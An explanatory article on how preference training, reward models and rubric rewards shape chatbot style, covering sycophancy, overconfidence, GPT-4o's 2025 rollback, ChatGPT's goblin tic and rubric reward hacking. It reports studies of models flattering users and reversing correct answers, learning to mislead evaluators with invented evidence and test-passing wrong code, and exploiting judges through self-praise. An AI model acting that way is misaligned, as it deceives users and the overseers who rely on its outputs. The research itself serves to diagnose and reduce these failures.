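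Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, made this comparison for the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". Readers often complain about this pattern because the model uses it to reject an idea that nobody had suggested. If a user says that a faster processor didn't help their slow computer, it is useful to reply that the problem is not the processor but the disk. The same contrast adds little if nobody has mentioned the processor.

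Five commercial models used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as the human texts in the study. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 classify 307 examples and then audited its labels. It labeled 52.8% correct but unnecessary, and only 1.3% wrong. Human writers also used the construction unnecessarily in 11 of 33 examples. The human figures are rough because they rest on few examples and the people were answering different prompts.

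Peng and colleagues then followed open models through instruction tuning. All five model families used the construction more after training on demonstrations. The two families with versions saved after DPO, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, used it even more after that stage. Both stages may therefore contribute to the construction's frequency.

The preference data show a similar pattern. Chosen answers were more likely than rejected ones to contain the construction, by 14.7% in Tülu 3's data and 26.5% in OLMo 2's. When only one answer in a pair contained it, that answer must therefore have been chosen at least 53% of the time in the first dataset and 56% in the second. Training can amplify small advantages like these, but the answers may have been chosen for other reasons, and models rather than people may have made some of the choices.

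Reward models often favour the construction too. Peng and colleagues compared the original wording with a version that reversed it to "Y, not X". When the contrast was unnecessary, three of the five reward models scored the original higher in about 68% to 77% of comparisons, excluding ties. A fourth had a weaker preference for it, and the fifth preferred the reversed version. Two language models used as judges also preferred answers that kept an unnecessary contrast to answers that left it out, though one did so only very slightly. Neither judge's preference for the contrast was stronger when it was useful. The researchers did not ask human readers which version they preferred.

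The results for these open models are also hard to apply to commercial ones. Ten of the 12 versions used the construction less than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, compared with 0.94 times in the human texts and between 2.4 and 8.7 times in the commercial models. Instruction tuning increased its use in the open models, but most of them still used it less than people did. The study can't show why the commercial models use it so much more.

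How much each training stage contributes may also depend on the size of the model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how varied the stories written by two sizes of OLMo 2 were. In the 7-billion-parameter model, learning from demonstrations reduced variety by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, demonstrations reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. These results concern variety, not particular words or sentence patterns, but they are a reason not to assume that one stage is always mainly responsible.

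In such comparisons, the base model's apparent style also depends on how researchers prompt it. Base models often fail to answer questions directly, so *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gives them three example answers first. The model may copy the style of these examples, and a copied habit could look like one learned in pretraining. To check for this, the researchers use one set of examples with lists and bold type and another with the formatting removed.

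Developers have traced at least one stock phrase to demonstrations. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), some prompts in OLMo 2's machine-generated training examples mentioned a model's knowledge cutoff date. The developers noticed that these examples were associated with answers that began "As an AI language model" or made up a cutoff date. They removed the examples from the data for later versions.

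Some demonstrations come from other companies' models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes a version of Olmo 3, a successor to OLMo 2, trained on about 2.2 million examples, some from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. A GPT model also judged some of the comparisons in its preference data. If OpenAI's raters liked a certain word, Olmo 3 could have picked it up from these examples even if no rater hired for Olmo 3 ever chose it.

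## Why do chatbots flatter and sound sure of themselves?

A flattering or confident tone can change what a reader believes. She may trust a weak business plan because a chatbot praised it, or a wrong date because the chatbot left out "probably". Raters' choices seem to encourage both habits. Raters tend to mark down answers that hedge, though only slightly in some datasets, while reward models can penalise hedging heavily. In some datasets, raters also favour answers that agree with the user, which is reasonable when the user is right, as is often the case.

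### Praise and changed answers

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks people's approval in unwanted ways. This can show in its style, as praise and warm agreement (calling a routine question brilliant, for example), or in its content, when it changes its answer or verdict to suit the user. Either can occur without the other, since a chatbot can correct a mistake warmly or endorse one with a flat "Yes". A developer who removes the compliments may therefore not get more honest answers. Changed answers are also harder to spot than praise, because a reader who sees only one answer can't tell that the chatbot would have told someone else the opposite.

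Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chat models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They asked for comments on poems, arguments and solutions to maths problems, then asked again after adding that the user liked or disliked the text. The comments on the same text became more positive or negative to match the user's opinion. When the user questioned a correct answer and asked whether the model was sure, the models often apologised, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

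### Do raters choose agreement?

Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendlier, more authoritative or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression on all 23 features correctly predicted the raters' choices on new pairs 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

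Matching the user's beliefs was always among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though an authoritative tone was a better predictor in some versions of the analysis. The effects were small, with no feature changing an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

The analysis did not separate users who were right from users who were wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made that distinction for three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. A model judge decided whether each user's claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. The judge matched the majority verdict of three researchers on 92% of the 299 answers checked. The table compares the winning and losing answers.

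| Dataset | Winner agreed more | Both agreed equally | Winner agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| LMArena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the answers differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time on HH-RLHF and LMArena, but only about 52% of the time on Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that raters teach models to flatter. Even so, in the idealised formula for preference training, with β at 0.1, a 59% preference would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer over its rival more than 30-fold.

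Some of the agreement that raters prefer is warranted. When the user made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable answer led by about 14 points on both HH-RLHF and LMArena. When the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points on LMArena and 3.4 on HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 on Community Alignment. LMArena's voters ask their own questions, so someone who asks whether she treated her sister fairly may be voting on answers that judge her own conduct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that such differences in the rater's role explain some of the gap, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and models.

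Raters may also choose a false answer because it is well argued. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that waking a sleepwalker is dangerous. For each, a model wrote one paragraph arguing persuasively for it and another explaining why it was wrong. Crowdworkers who were not allowed to look anything up usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. These crowdworkers did not hold the beliefs, so the experiment measures how well raters resist a persuasive falsehood rather than flattery. Raters who shared the belief might have resisted the falsehood less.

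The reward model behind Claude 2 did worse. It scored the persuasive falsehood above a one-line correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time, probably in part because the correction was so short and gave no reasons. In the hardest group of misconceptions, it still scored the falsehood above an explained correction 45% of the time. Sharma and colleagues warn that a few of their misconceptions may be true. This matters most in the hardest group, because they defined difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each statement being true.

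During reinforcement learning with this reward model, Claude 2 became more likely to adjust its comments to the user's taste and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated the user's mistakes less often. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so pretraining and demonstrations probably contributed. Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that stops agreement from increasing during preference training while otherwise changing the result as little as possible.

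### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. The next day it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

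In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and described the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". Willison (2025) called that account "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one OpenAI published on 2 May, comparing it to a good report on a service outage.

According to the second account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment. It did not publish a test that removed the changes one at a time, or say where the main signal came from. If that signal relied on paid raters, their judgements may have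 been limiting the sycophancy that user feedback encouraged.

OpenAI's checks before the launch gave conflicting results. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares their reactions. But some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in tone and style. Sycophancy was not explicitly part of their testing, and OpenAI had no separate test for it. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions, which it later called a mistake.

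OpenAI therefore overruled its testers' judgement about tone on the basis of users' average preferences. The testers had seen enough of the new version to notice that its manner had changed, whereas a thumbs-up applies to only one answer. But the testers' doubts are easier to take seriously in hindsight, and OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

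OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try an update first. Its first account also included plans to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and offer a choice of default personalities.

### Sycophancy after the rollback

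OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring its answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real ones and using the score as a reward, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast version 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, the fast version gave 69% fewer sycophantic answers than GPT-4o to free users and 75% fewer to paying users. These are OpenAI's own measurements. Because the score is a single number, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5 praises users less, gives in to them less, or both.

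When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI soon made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers. A model could in principle be warm without agreeing too readily, but it may be hard to train one that way. In a 2026 *Nature* paper cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

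Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested how a rubric for a kind tone could have this effect. They had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A model judge then used each rubric to train a small Llama model, and used a rubric favouring the opposite value to train another copy.

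After 1,000 training steps, the models trained for the 20 values agreed when they shouldn't have in 39.9% of test answers, compared with 36.9% for the models trained for the opposites. The gap was widest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, but the researchers had picked these values because they expected them to encourage agreement. When 20 values were picked at random, some increased this kind of agreement and others reduced it.

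The same researchers measured 14 commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. Preference training is standard across the industry, so such a wide range suggests that the training doesn't have to make a model sycophantic. The test messages were synthetic and designed to invite agreement, so ordinary conversations would probably give lower rates.

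Some of the agreement depends on what information the model has about the user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, with increases of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Models also gave way more often to users who seemed closed to disagreement (34.2%) than to those who seemed open to it (14.0%). A chatbot that stores information about its users could therefore become more sycophantic without any further training.

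### Why chatbots seldom say "probably"

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 284 multiple-choice questions from a range of subjects. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of the answers expressed either certainty or doubt, and the rest just stated the answer. When the prompt asked for reasoning or a level of confidence, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. The answers that expressed certainty were wrong 47% of the time.

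To find out why chatbots sound sure of themselves, Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3. The base model and the version trained on demonstrations expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the version trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often. Because the change appeared after the training on demonstrations, preference training is the most likely cause, although OpenAI may have changed other things between these versions.

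Raters also preferred answers that didn't hedge, but only slightly. Across four preference datasets, hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. When only one answer in a pair hedged, it therefore won at most about 47% of the time. Expressions of certainty were also a little more common in rejected answers, so raters preferred plain statements to both. One of the four datasets was synthetic, so people did not make all of these choices.

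A reward model trained on these datasets reacted much more strongly. Zhou and colleagues had it score answers to questions about capital cities, varying how the answers opened. Plain openings averaged 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged openings means the plain one would win more than 99% of the time. A plain answer is usually natural for a fact as simple as a capital city, but the raters' choices in the training data were much less lopsided.

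The same bias appears in more recent reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model tested scored wrong answers higher when direct than when hedged. When the correct answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The paper's correction reduced the bias, and the corrected models favoured hedges more on questions they were uncertain about.

A preference for plain statements over hedged ones can mislead readers even if nobody prefers answers that claim certainty. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw how an imaginary AI began its answers to hard questions about capital cities. They chose to rely on the AI nearly 90% of the time both when it said it was certain and when it simply began to state the answer. When it hedged, they usually chose to look the answer up.

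People were also slow to recover from an AI's misplaced confidence. In a 50-round game, one group saw five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. That group decided correctly in 86% of the rounds where the AI's wording matched its accuracy, compared with 97% for a group that never saw misleading wording. A third group, which saw five correct answers with unnecessary hedges, decided correctly in 98% of the other rounds. Each group had only 25 people, all from the United States.

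### Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

Hosking and colleagues found that raters tend to miss errors in authoritative prose, so a model could earn more reward by sounding authoritative than by being correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in training. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

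People then judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question about a passage and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements. After RLHF, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. The table also shows how often people accepted answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

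| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, human judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, LMArena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple automatic tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The later model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The earlier model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one choice and ended up supporting the other, which exposed the mistake. Both models invented evidence, but the later model's was more believable and included plausible statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests people wrote to check them. People spent as much time on the answers as before, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes.

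However, the training itself may have been faulty. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the RLHF unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the task. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. A fuller version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, says they did not repeat the tests with people. They consider the risk plausible but the reported effects "likely significantly inflated".

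People accepted more wrong answers from Wen and colleagues' trained models, and the critique does not dispute that such answers can be persuasive. But it is still uncertain whether properly conducted RLHF would produce them as often. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5 system card that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, because doing so successfully earns a high reward.

OpenAI responded by giving GPT-5's reasoning version tasks it could not complete and rewarding it for admitting this. In one test, the researchers asked about images they had removed. OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o3, gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, and GPT-5's reasoning version did so 9% of the time. Developers can reliably reward such admissions when they have made the task impossible themselves. A rater who can't check an answer doesn't know whether a hedge is warranted, and may still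 prefer the version without it.

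## What happens when a style is rewarded on purpose?

A developer who wants warmer or plainer answers can write that style down as a criterion, have a model judge score each answer against it, and train the chat model on the scores. But the chat model learns to produce whatever scores well, which can differ from what the developer meant. In 2026, for example, OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for a playful personality.

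### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used written criteria to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions about medicine and science. For each question, a stronger OpenAI model read a reference answer, wrote a list of criteria and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. An answer earns the points for a Pitfall by avoiding the mistake it describes.

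The model in training then wrote 16 answers to the question. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer met each criterion, and the researchers combined the verdicts into a reward:

$$r(y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here *w* is the weight of a criterion, and *c* is 1 if the judge finds that answer *y* meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the share of the available points that the answer earned.

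Suppose a rubric for the person panicking about a presentation has three criteria. The reply should suggest a practice run (Essential, 1.0), recommend sleep (Important, 0.7) and sound sympathetic (Optional, 0.3). The blunt reply meets the first two and earns 1.7 of 2 points, a reward of 0.85. The warm reply meets all three, for a reward of 1. A sympathetic reply that leaves out sleep gets only 0.65, so the low weight on tone keeps the model from giving up good advice to sound sympathetic.

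A low weight on sympathy limits the push towards it less than it might seem to. Gunjal and colleagues trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer with the others to the same prompt. GRPO usually subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If all 16 replies recommend practice and sleep, and half of them also sound sympathetic, the rewards are 1 and 0.85, which GRPO turns into +1 and −1. With a weight of 1.0 on sympathy, the rewards would be 1 and 0.63, but GRPO would still turn them into +1 and −1. Once the model reliably gives the right advice, it can learn only from differences in tone, whatever weight tone has.

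Gunjal and colleagues say that factual correctness must outweigh secondary qualities such as stylistic clarity. In one of their tests, though, removing the labels that marked each criterion's importance hardly changed the result. They also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked best overall, but a developer can't see how much style, or any other criterion, counted toward the mark.

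On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, models trained with the rubrics scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on a judge's overall mark without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers both in training and in this test, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. That is less likely to explain the gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions, which have a correct answer.

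### Rules against praise

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, wrote style into the rubrics for Kimi K2, an open model from July 2025. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, Kimi K2 judged its own responses by comparing them in pairs. It used general rubrics on clarity, conversation and tone, two prohibitions meant to prevent reward hacking, and rubrics that Moonshot's staff wrote for particular kinds of request.

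The general rubrics counter several habits that preference training tends to encourage. Answers should be succinct, with short paragraphs or compact lists, and should avoid long lists unless the task needs one. When the user wants a choice, the answer should commit to one option. The tone should suit the conversation, without flattery or remarks about how unusual the question is. Narrower prohibitions bar an answer from opening with a compliment to the user or the question, or from explaining why it is a good answer.

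A sentence in which an answer vouches for itself costs nothing to write, and a model judge may count it as evidence of quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-certification among the biases of model judges, beside verbosity and sycophancy, and writes the judge's score as

$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

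where *r*_true is the real quality of the answer, *B* is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and ε is random error. A model that hacks the reward raises *B* instead of *r*_true. Moonshot's prohibitions take away two cheap ways of raising it.

Moonshot admits that its rubrics may make Kimi K2 sound too certain when a question is ambiguous or a matter of opinion, because they penalise disclaimers and phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward decisive answers. Neither prohibition mentions hedging, but a hedge is also a remark about the answer, and a judge that penalises such remarks can easily penalise honest doubt too. Raters only slightly prefer answers without hedges, but these rubrics turned that preference into a rule.

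Moonshot first trained Kimi K2 as a judge on a mixture of public and in-house preference data, then let it weigh most of the rubrics against what it had already learned. Any preferences about prose in that data could therefore still affect its verdicts. Moonshot published no comparison of the model with and without the rubrics, so their effect on its style is unknown.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group arrived at nearly the same prohibitions in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. In early training runs, their model quickly learned to satisfy particular criteria without really improving. They examined the answers with suspiciously high rewards and wrote a filter against the patterns they found. The filter gives a score of zero to any answer that opens by praising the question or praises itself anywhere, however good the rest is. They report that the filter let them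 train for longer before the rewards became useless, but they give no figures.

The filter's instructions are public, so anyone can look for gaps in them. The check for opening praise catches only praise for the question in the first sentence, such as "This is a great question." Praise for the user, or praise for the question in the second sentence, would apparently get through.

### Prose that shouldn't sound like AI

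Huang and colleagues also tried to reward an overall writing style. They collected more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, models or both, and used them with about 5,000 training examples to turn the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B into Rubicon-preview.

Under one of the rubrics, "Plain Narrative", a judge scores voice, ideas and language from 1 to 5. The voice should be calm and restrained, insights should come from lived experience instead of a lecture, and the sentences should be short and plain, with concrete details. The judge must treat any hint of artificiality as a significant failure and reject clichés about life or hardship.

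| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3 | Fiction | 77.8 | 81.9 |
| WritingBench | Many kinds of writing | 75.7 | 80.1 |
| EQ-Bench3 | Emotional intelligence | 73.4 | 79.6 |
| Judgemark v2 | Judging creative writing | 56.2 | 69.2 |
| Collie | Writing under constraints | 35.8 | 40.3 |
| IFScale | Following many instructions at once | 54.7 | 60.8 |
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 83.6 | 81.7 |

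The average rose from 65.3 to 70.5, above the 68.1 of DeepSeek-V3, a model more than 20 times the size. But the largest gain was in judging other people's writing, and none of these scores directly measures whether prose sounds machine-made. Huang and colleagues use sample answers to support their claim about how the prose sounds.

In one sample, Rubicon-preview wrote ornate prose that the Plain Narrative rubric should have penalized. Asked when in its life it had felt most alive, the model made up a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. It described its body as "a symphony of ache" and the mountain as "not a challenge to conquer, but a companion", which uses the "not X, but Y" construction that readers complain about. The rubric that Huang and colleagues wrote for creative and empathetic answers may be partly responsible, because it rewards "linguistic sophistication" and "overall rhetorical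 artistry". The original model replied that it has no personal experiences and asked for the user's own story, which was better for a user who wanted an honest reply.

Rewarding one kind of answer also made others worse. When Huang and colleagues trained a model only on creativity and empathy, its score fell by 6.0 points on Collie and 5.9 on IFEval. Training only on instruction following lowered the EQ-Bench3 score by 2.2 points. They therefore trained in stages, with strict instructions first and creative and social tasks afterwards. The finished model's average on reasoning tests barely changed, from 73.8 to 73.4, but its score on a coding benchmark included in that average fell by 4.3 points.

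### The style OpenAI asks for

OpenAI publishes its aims for ChatGPT's style in the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. OpenAI describes one chapter as setting a warm, empathetic and helpful default manner, and another as guidance on formatting and delivery, with clarity and usability as the goal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also mentions directness, professionalism and avoiding sycophancy. The Spec's short example answers are partly meant to show the style OpenAI wants.

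Tone and style are among the easiest defaults to change. A model may adapt them to the context without an explicit request, for example by answering a casual message casually. Truthfulness and objectivity should change only if someone explicitly asks, so that a friendly conversation doesn't gradually make the model less accurate or objective.

OpenAI says it trains its models towards the Spec and tests them against it. It deliberately leaves out the training recipe, because the recipe may change while the intended behaviour stays the same. It says only that qualities such as personality and expressing uncertainty often need different techniques. It acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and says it treats these cases as serious bugs. A reader can use the Spec to argue that an answer is too flattering, but not to identify which demonstration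 or reward caused the flattery. A month later, OpenAI publicly explained one such habit.

### ChatGPT's goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company then began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked it to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The model was using the words in metaphors. One "little goblin" was harmless, and OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

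The words became much more common with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI noticed that many of them appeared in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's personalities. Its instructions called for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world and avoids taking serious subjects too seriously. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

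Playful instructions could explain some of this, but not why mentions of the creatures increased from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out. It tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI did not publish how much higher the scores were.

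The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as creature words became more common in answers with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without them. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so training that changes one can also change the other.

Training a model on its own answers can reinforce such a habit. OpenAI describes a loop in which reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain an unusual word, and the word becomes more frequent. Some of the answers containing it then become demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to use it. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" among GPT-5.5's demonstrations. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

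A loop like this could make even a very rare word noticeable. If a word appears in one answer in 10,000, a single round of training that multiplies its odds by 2.6 hardly matters. But if each new model starts at the rate its predecessor reached and is trained with the same reward, the word appears in about one answer in 85 after five rounds.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature words then became rarer in the reasoning version of GPT-5.4. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured these words and filtered training data that contained them. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and "goblin" and "gremlin" still appeared more often in GPT-5.5's output than in GPT-5.4's, even though GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option.

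OpenAI's employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the company added an instruction against it. The instruction, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), forbids the model to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the references back.

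The explanation depends on OpenAI's own analysis. Engadget and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* repeat its figures without checking them. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that trained the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, so its main evidence that the habit spread is that the two rates rose together. The evidence from GPT-5.5 supports the idea that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy instructions, but it doesn't show how much came from the reward and how much from the reused answers.

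OpenAI blames a reward signal for the habit and never mentions human raters in its account. It doesn't say whether the signal came from a rubric with a model judge, a reward model trained on people's choices, or something else. The goblin habit is good evidence that rewarding a broad style can teach a model a particular word that nobody asked for, but it doesn't show that raters liked the word.

### How models exploit a rubric

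OpenAI could correct the Nerdy reward because it could compare that reward's scores with others and then remove it. A preference spread over thousands of raters' votes is harder to find and remove. People can also argue about written criteria before training begins. For example, someone reading Moonshot's rubrics could have predicted the problem with hedging.

A model can also learn to pass the criteria without writing better answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, including Gunjal, measures how often this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and more expensive.

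At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the model had just started to meet, according to its training judge. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the same answers. A credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it, so the table probably understates the number of wrong credits.

| Training judge | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
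|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was therefore false. The medical model's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score kept improving until the end of training.

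Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. Of 53,447 credits given wrongly, 36% went to answers that met only part of a multi-part criterion. Another 35% went to answers that only implied the required point or left out its support, and 29% went to answers that matched the criterion too loosely, for example by covering the right topic without making the right claim. The criteria were about medicine and science, but style criteria are open to similar mistakes. A judge checking for "clear, well-organised communication" could pass an organised but unclear answer because it has headings.

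A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. Even when Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the stronger judge, models that saw the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while models that judged without it preferred the original's. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less concise, less relevant and less accurate. Most of the gains were on criteria for whether an answer contains something, and these gains went together with longer answers that made more claims. This evidence is correlational, and the judges without a rubric have their own preferences. Still, it suggests that a rubric can make answers longer even if no rater prefers length, because a rubric that lists ten points to mention and has no criterion for brevity favours an answer that mentions all ten.

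Training on rubrics doesn't always make answers longer. In *Autorubric* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on experts' criteria for following instructions raised its average rubric score from 0.756 to 0.795, while its answers became 33% shorter, falling from 1,097 to 733 tokens. The test covered only 81 prompts, and the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best version of the model, so the gain in score may be slightly inflated. The drop in length is too large for this choice to have affected it much.

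Adding up points gives a model another way to score well with a poor answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. With Gunjal and colleagues' weights, three Optional criteria are worth 0.9 points together, and one Important criterion is worth 0.7. If the rubric gave points for a friendly opening, a heading and a closing summary, an answer could gain more from those than it lost by leaving out an important fact.

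### Repairing the criteria

Huang and colleagues change how the points add up. Failing a critical criterion can cancel the reward for everything else, and beyond a certain level, doing better on one quality adds less and less reward. A model that is already friendly enough then gains little by becoming friendlier. This could also weaken the effect in GRPO, because answers that are all friendly enough would get nearly the same reward for tone.

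Other researchers change the criteria. *RubricArmor* repairs faults in a rubric before training starts. *AMARIS* (2026) revises rubrics during training, and its instructions to the revising model include a sample lesson about style: a criterion for wit tends to produce sarcasm. The lesson is an illustration, not an experimental result, but it resembles the goblin case, where a model learned an easy substitute for playfulness.

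*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some rubric criteria at each training step. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger model from another family score the same answers to check whether the model being trained is exploiting the training judge. If one judge is simply more generous, the gap between their scores stays constant. A growing gap means the model is learning to exploit the training judge.

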